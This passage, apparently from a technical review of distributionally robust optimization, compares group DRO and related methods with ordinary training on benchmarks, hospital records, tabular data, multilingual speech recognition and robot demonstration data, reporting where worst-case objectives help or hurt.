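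Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which ordinary training does much worse after the shift, so every dataset leaves room for improvement. Where they could, they also checked that the test data were not simply harder. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to detect in a densely planted field whatever the training data. A detector trained partly on images from the test regions reached 63.3% accuracy there, compared with 49.6% for one trained without them, so most of that gap comes from the shift.

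They then trained models with group DRO, using the domains as groups.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 on new cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |

Group DRO helped only on CivilComments. It scored lower than ordinary training on the other nine datasets, although some of the differences are too small to mean much. On Camelyon17, for example, the two methods differed by 1.9 points, while repeated runs of the same method varied by six or seven. The drop in macro F1 on iWildCam is well outside the variation between runs. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score and counts every species equally.

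Even on CivilComments, the worst-case objective may explain only part of the improvement. CORAL and IRM, two methods designed for other purposes, reached 65.6% and 66.3%, and Koh and colleagues attribute these methods' gains to an implementation that sampled the minority group more often. Group DRO's 70.0% is still far below the 92.2% that ordinary training averaged over all comments.

The failures elsewhere are less surprising given that group DRO's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training hospitals, and a new hospital is not such a mixture. Lowering the loss at the hardest training hospital helps only if the new one is difficult for similar reasons. In a wildlife survey, for example, the hardest camera may be hard only because its pictures are blurred, and giving those pictures extra weight teaches the model little about other cameras.

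A weakness can also be invisible in the training data. In FMoW, one of the combined datasets, the task is to classify land use in satellite images, and the test images come from later years than the training images. Accuracy differed between world regions only on images from the later years. Group DRO therefore had no regional gap to close during training, and its worst-region accuracy was 30.8%, against 32.3% for ordinary training.

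### Two benchmarks from 2023

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested which kinds of subpopulation shift the methods of the time could handle. They trained more than 10,000 models for their benchmark, SubpopBench, which covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They sorted the datasets by main difficulty: a misleading cue, a rare class, a rare attribute such as an under-represented demographic group, or an attribute missing from the training data. In the hardest setting, with no group labels even for validation, the methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy for misleading cues and rare classes. They helped little with rare attributes, and tended to do worse than ordinary training when attributes were missing.

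Without group labels, group DRO treated each class as a group. In two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the classes were images with and without an abnormality. These groups were much less balanced in CheXpert, where one class makes up about 90% of the images, than in MIMIC-CXR, where the split is about 60 to 40.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO over classes | Equal sampling of classes |
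|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.5% |

Equal sampling does as well as group DRO, so the large gain on CheXpert probably comes mostly from correcting the class imbalance and little from the search for a worst case.

Yang and colleagues also found that, across models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower precision on the worst class and poorer calibration. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and a model is well calibrated if, say, 5% of the patients to whom it gives a 5% risk have the outcome. A classifier that predicts the rare class more readily will identify more true cases but raise more false alarms, and its probabilities for that class will be too high. Poor calibration matters in a hospital because staff may act on the probability itself.

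Some of the shifts in SubpopBench are artificial, including those in Waterbirds and in a pneumonia dataset for which researchers selected X-rays so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients came from another. Part of the evidence that robust methods can deal with misleading cues therefore still comes from constructed examples.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use tables of records. In one task, a model predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and the test patients were admitted by a different route from those in the training data. In another, a model predicts deaths in intensive care among patients with a different type of insurance from those in the training data. The methods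 included DRO with a chi-squared set, CVaR and group DRO. None consistently beat well-tuned standard models.

Accuracy after the shift closely followed accuracy before it, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods. Accuracy before the shift and the change in how common each label was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but by doing worse on the original population. A narrower gap is not an advantage in itself, because a model that falls from 80% to 74% is still more useful in the new place than one that falls from 75% to 72%.

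The models compared differed in type as well as in training objective. Gardner and colleagues used simple neural networks for the DRO methods, while several of the standard models were boosted decision trees, which are often stronger on tabular data.

### Predicting outcomes from hospital records

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed test on medical records. It covers five prediction tasks defined from three databases.

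| Database | Patients | Outcome to predict | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford) | 212,140 | Death in hospital; stay of at least 7 days; readmission within 30 days | Records from before the admission date |
| MIMIC-III (Boston) | 21,139 | Death in hospital | First 48 hours in intensive care |
| eICU (many US hospitals) | 30,680 | Death in hospital | First 48 hours in intensive care |

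The researchers divided the patients into groups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, using one attribute at a time. The study therefore measures whether a model serves some patients worse than others. It does not test a move to a new hospital, because the test patients were a quarter of the same cohort.

Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all patients, ignoring groups, with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, and choosing the training settings and stopping time by the worst group's result. They also tested five variants of group DRO, which differ in how the adversary identifies the worst-off group. The simplest uses each group's loss. Another first subtracts the loss expected from the frequency of the outcome alone. Two add a correction for group size, one favouring large groups and the other small ones. The last, which Pfohl and colleagues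 devised, uses the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Ordinary training gave an overall AUC of 0.827 for predicting deaths in the Stanford data. The AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.84 across categories of race and ethnicity, and from 0.73 to 0.89 across age groups. The youngest and oldest patients both had an AUC of 0.73, so there seemed to be room for improvement at least for them.

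Hardly any method improved on ordinary training. The table gives the clearest exceptions, as changes from that baseline. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and estimated true risk, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Method | Group and measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO by age | Ages 75–89, calibration error | −0.0037 | −0.0057 to −0.00045 |
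| Equal sampling | Black patients, calibration error | −0.0035 | −0.0089 to −0.00048 |
| Separate models | Ages 18–29, calibration error | −0.0030 | −0.0052 to −0.00058 |
| Separate models | Ages 30–44, calibration error | −0.0027 | −0.0044 to −0.0016 |
| Selection by worst group's AUC | Women, AUC | +0.0070 | 0.00019 to 0.015 |

The first row shows the only improvement that DRO made for any group in this task. Predictions for patients aged 75 to 89, about 4% of whom died, became more accurate by about 0.4 percentage points. Even this may be luck, because 13 groups and three measures give 39 comparisons for each method, and a method that changed nothing would be expected to show about one improvement at this level of confidence. The last row also involved a trade-off, because selecting models by the worst group's AUC made calibration worse overall.

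When patients were grouped by age, DRO raised loss and calibration error and lowered the AUC, especially for younger patients. The variant based on the AUC worsened performance the most, and the one that corrected for the frequency of the outcome worsened it the least. When patients were grouped by sex, or by race and ethnicity, the variants performed much like one another and like ordinary training.

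Results on the other tasks were similar. In predicting long stays, separate models and some forms of DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss. In predicting readmission, no method beat ordinary training. In predicting deaths in intensive care, ordinary training did best overall, for the worst group, and for each group separately.

Two features of the study limit its conclusions. Pfohl and colleagues trained with DRO using the network size, learning rate and dropout that had worked best for ordinary training, although they did tune when to stop. On images, group DRO had needed much stronger regularisation than usual, so it might have done somewhat better here with its own settings. Some groups also had few deaths. The Stanford cohort has 24,638 patients aged 18 to 29, but only about 170 of them died, and the interval for that group's AUC under ordinary training runs from 0.64 to 0.80.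 The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but a large and general one, like the one group DRO produced on Waterbirds, would have been visible in the bigger groups.

### Why there was so little to gain

A group's loss may be high because the recorded information predicts the outcome poorly, because there are too few examples to learn from, or because one model cannot fit both this group and the others. Reweighting the groups addresses only the last problem, since it adds no information and no patients.

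The losses in these studies make this precise. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of death for a patient with record $x$, and $f(x)$ the model's estimate. The expected loss on group $g$ is then

$$L_g(f)=H_g+\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*(X)\,\|\,f(X))\big].$$

$H_g$ is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second term is the model's error, which is zero if $f=p^*$. A network flexible enough to represent $p^*$ can therefore reach the lowest possible loss on every group at once. That model is then optimal for ordinary training, for group DRO and for any fixed weighting of the groups. The Stanford records include age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs, so a flexible network can learn a different rule for each group if the data support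 it.

Real training data are limited, so no network reaches $p^*$ exactly. But if a network gets about as close as the data allow for every group, the remaining differences in loss between groups are mostly differences in $H_g$, which no choice of weights can reduce.

The adversary will still respond to them. Suppose a model knew nothing except the death rate in each age band. Its loss would be about 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 89, of whom 4.1% died, and about 0.04 for those aged 30 to 44, of whom 0.6% died. Plain group DRO would shift its weight to the oldest patients because more of them die, even if the model served them as well as anyone could. With all the weight on that band, the network would in effect learn from 17% of the cohort. This is a plausible reason for the harm to younger patients, and it fits the finding that correcting for the frequency of the outcome did the least damage.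 (Speech recognition has a similar problem with unequal loss scales.)

The results from the separate models support the same explanation. If a network trained only on older patients predicts their deaths no better than a pooled network trained on everyone, then giving older patients more weight in the pooled network is unlikely to improve predictions for them either. The pooled network also benefits from what the groups have in common, such as the meaning of a particular diagnosis.

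Waterbirds was different because the background helped the network classify the large groups but led to errors on the small ones. Dividing data by age, sex and ethnicity does not by itself create groups in which a normally useful cue leads to errors.

Noisy data can produce large disparities without any such conflict. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to train models to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of examples was not the cause. Training models only on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the disparities. Koh and colleagues concluded that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and left the dataset out of WILDS. DRO would have given more weight to these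 records, which were already plentiful and could not support better predictions.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on these groups, or recording additional information that makes their outcomes easier to predict. They add that their results do not show that ordinary training is fair. A model can be as accurate as the records permit even when those records reflect unequal care.

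### When the rule changes

Better data on existing patients may still not prepare a model for a hospital that works differently. Suppose one hospital orders a certain blood test only for patients who look seriously ill, and 10% of those tested die. A second hospital tests nearly everyone, and 3% of those tested die. A model trained on the first hospital's records will overestimate the risk at the second, where having had the test doesn't imply that a patient looked seriously ill.

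An adversary who may reweight only the inputs cannot create this change. If the original distribution is $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and the adversary gives input $x$ the weight $w(x)$, the new distribution is

$$w(x)\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The rule $p(y\mid x)$ is the same as before. The adversary can raise the share of tested patients from 20% to 80%, but 10% of tested patients still die in every distribution in the set.

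Other uncertainty sets do allow the rule to change, but not necessarily in the right direction. If the adversary can reweight individual patients, it gives more weight to outcomes the model rated unlikely, because they have the higher loss. When the model predicts a 10% risk of death, those outcomes are deaths, so training pushes the prediction above 10%, further from the 3% at the second hospital. Using hospitals as groups helps only within the range of the training hospitals. If the death rates among tested patients at two training hospitals are 6% and 10%, every mixture of the two has a rate between those figures.

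Changes of this sort are common in medicine. Koh and colleagues cite a model whose performance fell when a hospital switched electronic record systems, and note that clinical procedures and outcome definitions also change over time. Gardner and colleagues expect nearly every real shift to combine changes in the inputs, the label frequencies and the rule itself, in unknown proportions. To prepare for a changed rule, a developer needs data from places where the rule differs, or knowledge of which relationships are likely to hold elsewhere.

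### DRO for tabular foundation models

Newer results are more favourable to DRO. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, published in October, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) used group DRO to adapt TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Developers pretrain such a network on many tables. It then takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels of other rows, usually without further training.

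TabPFN makes each prediction by giving different amounts of attention to the labelled rows. In a simulation where two small groups made up 10% of the data, only 23% of the attention from a typical small-group row went to rows in its own group. Kim and colleagues adjusted this by training 8,320 of the network's parameters, or 0.016% of the total. They clustered the training rows within each class by TabPFN's internal representation, used the clusters in place of true group labels, and minimised the worst cluster's loss. In the simulation, this raised the share of attention within the small groups to 56%.

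They then tested the method on five standard datasets (income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi journeys) and on census data from three US states.

| Data | Mean group accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard datasets | 73.75% → 79.31% | 47.94% → 72.57% |
| Census income, same state | 79.64% → 79.21% | 66.80% → 71.06% |
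| Census income, new state | 78.15% → 78.54% | 64.17% → 68.32% |
| Census income, Massachusetts only | 83.01% → 79.96% | 77.02% → 70.93% |

The gain of almost 25 points on the standard datasets is consistent with the hospital study, because the groups are defined differently. Kim and colleagues combined each attribute with the label, so one group might be weekend visitors to a shop who buy something. About 85% of the shopping sessions end without a purchase, and a model that rarely predicts a purchase will do badly on every group of buyers. The mean in the table also counts every group equally, whatever its size. A model that predicts the rare class more often can therefore raise both figures while making more mistakes in the population as a whole. Such a change would not raise the AUC in the hospital study, and it might worsen calibration.

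Balancing seems to explain much of the result. An existing method for a similar foundation model, which uses true group labels to choose a context with equal numbers from each group, reached 72.00% on the worst group and a mean of 80.05% without DRO. But giving rare classes more weight while fine-tuning TabPFN raised the worst-group figure only to 48.35%. That run followed the standard fine-tuning procedure, whereas the DRO version kept the training step with the best validation accuracy on its worst estimated group, so model selection may explain part of the difference. Across 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues had found that selecting models by overall accuracy lost 10.2 points of worst-group accuracy relative to the best available choice, while selecting by accuracy on the worst class lost only 2.4.

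Information about groups improved worst-group accuracy more than the worst-case principle did on its own. Kim and colleagues report results from a 2025 study by Tong and co-authors, in which DRO reweighted individual rows of the same five datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 47.8% with a chi-squared set, 45.6% with CVaR and 43.2% with a KL set, close to the 44.7% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Group DRO with the true groups reached 71.8%.

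The tests across states are the closest to a natural shift, since the model had no data from the state where it was tested. The gain there was about four points. A second version of the method did better, at 71.89% on the worst group. It builds several prediction rules from different subsets of the training data and lets the adversary both mix them and move the inputs slightly. Its uncertainty set therefore allows for some change in the rule that links a person's record to their income. This may be why it did better across states but not on the five standard datasets, where it reached 69.31%.

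Estimated groups can also reduce accuracy. In Massachusetts, the first version lowered both accuracies, and for a model trained there and tested in Michigan, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.86% to 66.43%. With the true groups, the same adaptation reached 79.27% in Massachusetts and 76.36% in Michigan, so the clusters are a more likely cause of the losses than the DRO objective.

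## Speech recognition across languages

Speech recognisers that cover many languages are much more accurate in some than in others. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports a model with a character error rate of at most 10% in 78% of 1,570 languages, which leaves about 340 above that level. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) found that group DRO often made recognition worse, sometimes in the language it should have protected. This happened even though languages seem like ideal groups for the method, since developers know the language of every recording and every language appears in the training data. As with the hospital records, a group's loss did not reliably show how much the model could improve on that group. In speech, much of the distortion in the loss comes from the length of the recordings.

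### A loss that grows with length

A recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and gives each character a probability in each frame. The training transcript does not show which frames belong to which character. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss function introduced in 2006, therefore adds up the probabilities of every alignment that produces the transcript. An alignment assigns a character or a blank to each frame, and merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks turns it into text. The word "to" has five valid alignments over three frames (tto, too, –to, t–o and to–, where – is a blank) and 15 over four frames.

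The probability of an alignment is the product of its frame probabilities. For a recording $X$ with $D$ frames and a transcript $Y$, the loss is

$$-\log\sum_{Z}\ \prod_{d=1}^{D}p(z_d\mid X),$$

where the sum runs over the valid alignments $Z$. Each extra frame multiplies every product by another number below 1. Longer recordings have more valid alignments, but usually not enough to compensate.

Suppose a model gives 90% probability to the right symbol in every frame. A single alignment then accounts for almost the whole sum, and the loss is about 0.105 per frame. A 100-frame recording has a loss of 10.5, and a 300-frame recording has a loss of 31.6. The model transcribes both perfectly, since the right symbol is always the most probable.

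Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because many of its recordings were long, even though it was among the best-recognised languages. In one of their datasets, Spanish recordings average 11.1 seconds and German recordings 4.8 seconds. An ordinarily trained model had an error rate of 7% on Spanish, compared with 30% on Hebrew and 90% on Japanese.

### How one language takes all the weight

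Suppose two languages start with equal weights and have constant losses of 100 and 60. With a step size of 0.01, each of group DRO's exponential updates multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e^{0.01\times40}\approx1.49$. After ten updates the ratio is about 55 to 1, and the language with the higher loss has 98% of the weight.

When a language's loss is high because its recordings are long, extra training reduces the loss only a little, so group DRO keeps increasing that language's weight and the model hardly trains on the others. In the runs that Bartelds and colleagues plotted, the weights swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and for long periods a single language had almost all the weight.

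### Two repairs

CTC-DRO first makes each loss cover about the same amount of audio. Each batch contains recordings from one language with a total duration close to a fixed target, roughly 50 seconds in the experiments, and the algorithm sums their losses instead of averaging them. If each second of audio added exactly 1 to the loss, the average per recording would be 11.1 for Spanish and 4.8 for German, because Spanish recordings are longer on average, but the sum over 50 seconds would be 50 for both. The algorithm updates the language weights only after it has processed at least one batch from every language.

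The seemingly simpler approach of dividing each recording's loss by its length failed in tests. With group DRO, dividing by the number of frames raised the worst language's error rate from 86.6% to 91.5% for one model and from 78.4% to 81.2% for another. Dividing by the number of characters in the transcript was worse still. Bartelds and colleagues point out that the division also shrinks the gradients of long recordings, which contain the most information. The tests do not show what would happen if the division affected only the group weights.

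The second repair smooths the weight update. With $L_g$ for the loss of group $g$ and $q_g$ for its weight, the new rule is

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}.$$

The step size is $\eta_q$, and $\alpha$ is a smoothing parameter that the developer tunes. A group that already has a large weight now gets a smaller increase for the same loss. The weights stop changing when $L_g/(q_g+\alpha)$ is equal for all groups, which means that $q_g+\alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$. Since the weights of the $G$ groups sum to 1, they settle at

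$$q_g=\frac{(1+G\alpha)\,L_g}{\sum_h L_h}-\alpha,$$

provided that none of these values is negative. For losses of 100 and 60 and $\alpha=0.5$, the first weight is $2\times100/160-0.5=0.75$ and the second is 0.25. These are also the weights that maximise $\sum_g\log(q_g+\alpha)L_g$, whereas group DRO's adversary maximises $\sum_g q_gL_g$. The logarithm makes each further increase in a group's weight worth less to the adversary.

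| Weight of the group with loss 100 | Group DRO | Smoothed update, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 update | 60% | 60% |
| After 2 updates | 69% | 66% |
| After 5 updates | 88% | 72% |
| After 10 updates | 98% | 75% |

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the weights become proportional to the losses, which here means 62.5% and 37.5%. A larger $\alpha$ restores the behaviour of group DRO. When $\alpha$ is 1.5 or more, the first group in this example eventually receives all the weight.

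### Results on ML-SUPERB 2.0

The experiments used *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a benchmark for multilingual speech models that emphasises robustness across languages. It covers 141 languages with data from 15 collections. Bartelds and colleagues drew five sets of six languages. Each set had two from the 10% of languages with the lowest error rates in earlier work, two from the 10% with the highest, and two from in between. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, MMS and XLS-R, which differ mainly in their pretraining data. MMS was pretrained on 1,406 languages and XLS-R on 128. In the balanced experiments, each language had one hour of training data and ten minutes of test data. For the first two sets, the researchers also trained on all the available data, which gave some languages more hours than others.

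The character error rate is the number of characters inserted, omitted or wrong in a transcript, as a percentage of the characters in the correct text. Insertions can push it above 100%. In the table, the worst language can differ between methods.

| Set and model | Worst language: ordinary | Group DRO | CTC-DRO | Average: ordinary | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, MMS | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
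| 1, XLS-R | 64.9% | 78.4% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| 2, MMS | 49.4% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| 2, XLS-R | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| 3, MMS | 34.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 15.3% |
| 3, XLS-R | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| 4, MMS | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| 4, XLS-R | 29.7% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
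| 5, MMS | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| 5, XLS-R | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 23.8% |
| 1, all data, MMS | 67.5% | 96.3% | 62.8% | 25.6% | 37.8% | 22.8% |
| 1, all data, XLS-R | 92.1% | 90.8% | 67.5% | 35.6% | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| 2, all data, MMS | 66.9% | 105.4% | 48.1% | 19.5% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| 2, all data, XLS-R | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 44.0% | 18.8% |

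Plain group DRO raised the average error in all 14 comparisons and the worst language's error in seven. Error often rose most for languages with shorter recordings. In set 1, Min Nan had the shortest recordings, averaging 2.6 seconds, and the highest error rate with MMS, which group DRO raised from 60.8% to 86.6%. In set 5, German and English recordings last about 5 seconds and those in the other four languages more than 10. With MMS, group DRO raised the error on German from 5.4% to 27.6% and on English from 11.1% to 27.0%. Length does not explain every increase, because group DRO also raised MMS's error on Cantonese, which has the longest recordings in set 2.

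CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in every row and the lowest average error in all but one. It added less than 2% to training time. In the version published in 2026, Bartelds and colleagues report that it cut error by up to 47.1% for the worst language and 32.9% on average, both for XLS-R on set 2 with all the data. Even in that setting, the error rate on Cantonese remained above 50%, too high for a usable transcript.

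The worst-case objective produced only part of these gains. In February 2025, Bartelds and colleagues reported reductions of up to 65.9% and 47.7%, compared with ordinary training without length-matched batches. When they later gave the baseline those batches too, its worst-language error with XLS-R on set 1 fell from 187.9% to 64.9%, compared with 57.6% for CTC-DRO. The baseline figures for the experiments with all the data are the same in both versions of the paper, so the reductions of 47.1% and 32.9% may still include some benefit from the batches. On balanced data, the largest reductions are 37.7% and 20.4%.

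Some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance. Bartelds and colleagues repeated the balanced experiments on sets 1 and 3 with four random seeds. On set 1, CTC-DRO reduced XLS-R's worst-language error in all four runs, by 17.9 points on average, and MMS's in three, by 2.1 points. On set 3, it helped each model in only two of the four runs, and XLS-R's worst-language error was on average 1.5 points higher than with ordinary training. The researchers also selected the DRO models by their worst-language error on validation data, which favours those models on this measure.

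Lowering the error on the worst language raised it on some other languages. With MMS on set 5, CTC-DRO cut the error on Japanese from 90.0% to 57.5% but raised it on Hebrew from 30.2% to 39.2% and on German from 5.4% to 10.9%. In a larger test with 18 languages and all the data, XLS-R's worst-language error fell from 95.5% to 72.9% and its average from 28.2% to 25.4%, but its error rose on Swati from 7.5% to 26.4% and on Guarani from 9.4% to 21.1%. MMS's worst-language error barely changed in the same test, from 70.6% to 70.0%.

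### Removing one repair at a time

Bartelds and colleagues then removed each repair in turn, using the balanced data of set 5.

| Training method | MMS, worst language | MMS, average | XLS-R, worst language | XLS-R, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.0% | 26.0% | 114.8% | 29.9% |
| CTC-DRO | 57.5% | 24.3% | 71.5% | 23.8% |
| Without length-matched batches | 84.6% | 29.5% | 115.2% | 50.6% |
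| Without smoothing | 102.1% | 97.9% | 194.2% | 61.4% |

Both repairs are necessary, but smoothing matters more. Without smoothing, MMS has an average error of 97.9% and recognises almost nothing in any language, compared with an average error of 29.2% for plain group DRO. A plausible reason is that the length-matched version sums the losses in a batch, whereas group DRO averages them. The sums are several times larger, so at the same step size the unsmoothed weights collapse onto one language much faster.

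The target duration also matters, at least for XLS-R. When the researchers halved it, CTC-DRO reduced XLS-R's worst-language error by 15.8% instead of 37.7%, and the model's average error was slightly higher than with ordinary training. For MMS, the reduction in worst-language error was almost the same at both durations.

### When losses can be compared

Taking the maximum over groups makes sense only if a higher loss in one group means that the model performs worse on that group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so adding 50 to the loss of every Spanish recording would not change which model is best. But it could make Spanish the worst group and change the model that group DRO selects. Słowik and Bottou note in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) that slightly improving performance on a group with bad cameras can massively reduce performance on all the others.

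Group DRO's weights can collapse onto one group even when the groups' losses are comparable. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*, pretrained a model to predict codes for hidden stretches of speech. Their groups were four random codebooks, which assign different codes to the same recordings. The four losses were within 2% of one another, yet group DRO put all the weight on the codebook with the largest loss. After fine-tuning on five languages, the average word error rate was 9.1% with group DRO and 8.9% with equal weights. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from equal weights to group DRO lowered the rate to 8.4%.

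With a penalty coefficient $\lambda$, the weights are proportional to $e^{L_g/\lambda}$, so they depend on the differences between losses. At $\lambda=1$, which gave the best result, the four codebooks had weights between 23% and 28%. The same coefficient would be useless for losses of 100 and 60, because the weights would differ by a factor of $e^{40}$. CTC-DRO's smoothed weights depend only on the ratios of the losses, so they stay the same if every loss doubles.

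Neither kind of smoothing removes the irreducible part of a group's loss, which remains however well the model learns. Background noise, unclear speech and inconsistent transcripts can all contribute to it. Suppose 90 of the first language's loss of 100 is irreducible, and 20 of the second language's loss of 60. The model can then improve by at most 10 on the first language and by 40 on the second, but the smoothed update still gives the first language 75% of the weight. The smoothed update limits the harm from a misleading comparison of losses but doesn't correct the comparison. With $\alpha=0.5$, the second language would lose all its weight if its loss stayed below a third of the first's.

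In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give a small example in which the irreducible part alone determines the choice. A model must predict data from two sources with a single number, and its loss is the squared error. The first source always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

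| Prediction | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26 instead of 0.29. This lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 and raises it on the constant one by 0.21. No prediction can have a loss below 0.25 on the random source, so nearly all of the loss that DRO minimises is noise.

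Bartelds and colleagues argue that the ideal loss for group DRO would correct for length and count only the loss above the irreducible level. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues approximated this excess loss for text by subtracting the loss of a simple model trained on each topic. Bartelds and colleagues know of no simple model that would reliably measure how difficult a language is in speech recognition, and training a full recogniser for each language would require much more computation.

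## Choosing training data for robot policies

A robot policy is a model that takes a robot's observations, usually camera images and an instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. In imitation learning, developers train the policy to reproduce demonstrations, which people mostly record by steering a robot remotely. If the demonstrator took action $a$ in situation $s$, the loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives that action.

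Robot demonstrations are slow to collect, so laboratories pool them. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and 21 institutions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). The recordings differ in robot, camera, task and operator skill, and developers must decide how often to sample each dataset during training. Sampling in proportion to size lets a few huge datasets dominate, while sampling equally repeats the small ones many times. Developers have often made this choice by judgement. For example, the RT-X policies released with Open X-Embodiment used only 12 of its more than 60 datasets, with weights that experts chose by intuition (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024, *Re-Mix*).

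Group DRO can set the dataset weights automatically. It treats each dataset as a group, and the adversary gives more weight to the groups that need more emphasis. The developer keeps the weights, discards the robust model that produced them, and trains the final policy without DRO on data mixed in those proportions.

### Excess loss

Plain group DRO gives too much weight to erratic demonstrations, as it does to noisy speech recordings. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) illustrates this with two datasets and two policies, a reference and a proxy. Developers train the reference policy on all the data in the ordinary way and then keep it fixed. They train the proxy policy only to find the weights for the data.

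| | Lowest attainable loss | Reference loss | Proxy loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A (noise) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Dataset B (learnable) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Plain group DRO compares the proxy's losses, 0.90 and 0.60, and puts all the weight on A, where no policy can improve. The excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference's. It is zero on A and 0.10 on B, so an adversary who maximises excess loss puts all the weight on B. The objective becomes

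$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on dataset $i$ and $q_i$ is its weight. The reference losses are constants, so they do not change the direction in which any one dataset pulls the proxy's parameters. They only change the weights.

Agarwal and Zhang proposed a stricter version, called regret, which subtracts the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on the group. The proxy's regret on B is 0.40, four times its excess loss, because the reference's loss on B is 0.50 and the lowest achievable loss is 0.20. Once the proxy's loss on B falls to 0.50, its excess loss is zero, and B appears to have as little room for improvement as A. Excess loss can therefore make a dataset that the reference learned badly look like noise.

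Computing regret takes more work because it requires an estimate of the lowest loss on each distribution. The algorithm in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) runs a separate optimisation for each distribution to get this estimate. For pooled robot data, this would mean training a policy on each dataset alone. Some of these datasets contain only about 100 demonstrations, which a large network can memorise.

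Choosing by regret can lead to a bad choice even when the regret is calculated exactly. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two groups, whose lowest attainable losses are 0 and 0.40. When the small constant in their example is set to 0.01, the two serious candidates are as follows.

| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
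| Model H | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising the worst regret selects G, which is better than H by 0.01 on group 1 and worse by 0.50 on group 2. Plain DRO selects H, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Regret is misleading here because only a model that fails on group 2 can reach a loss of 0 on group 1, so a loss of 0 is a poor standard for a model that has to serve both groups.

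### DoReMi and language-model pretraining

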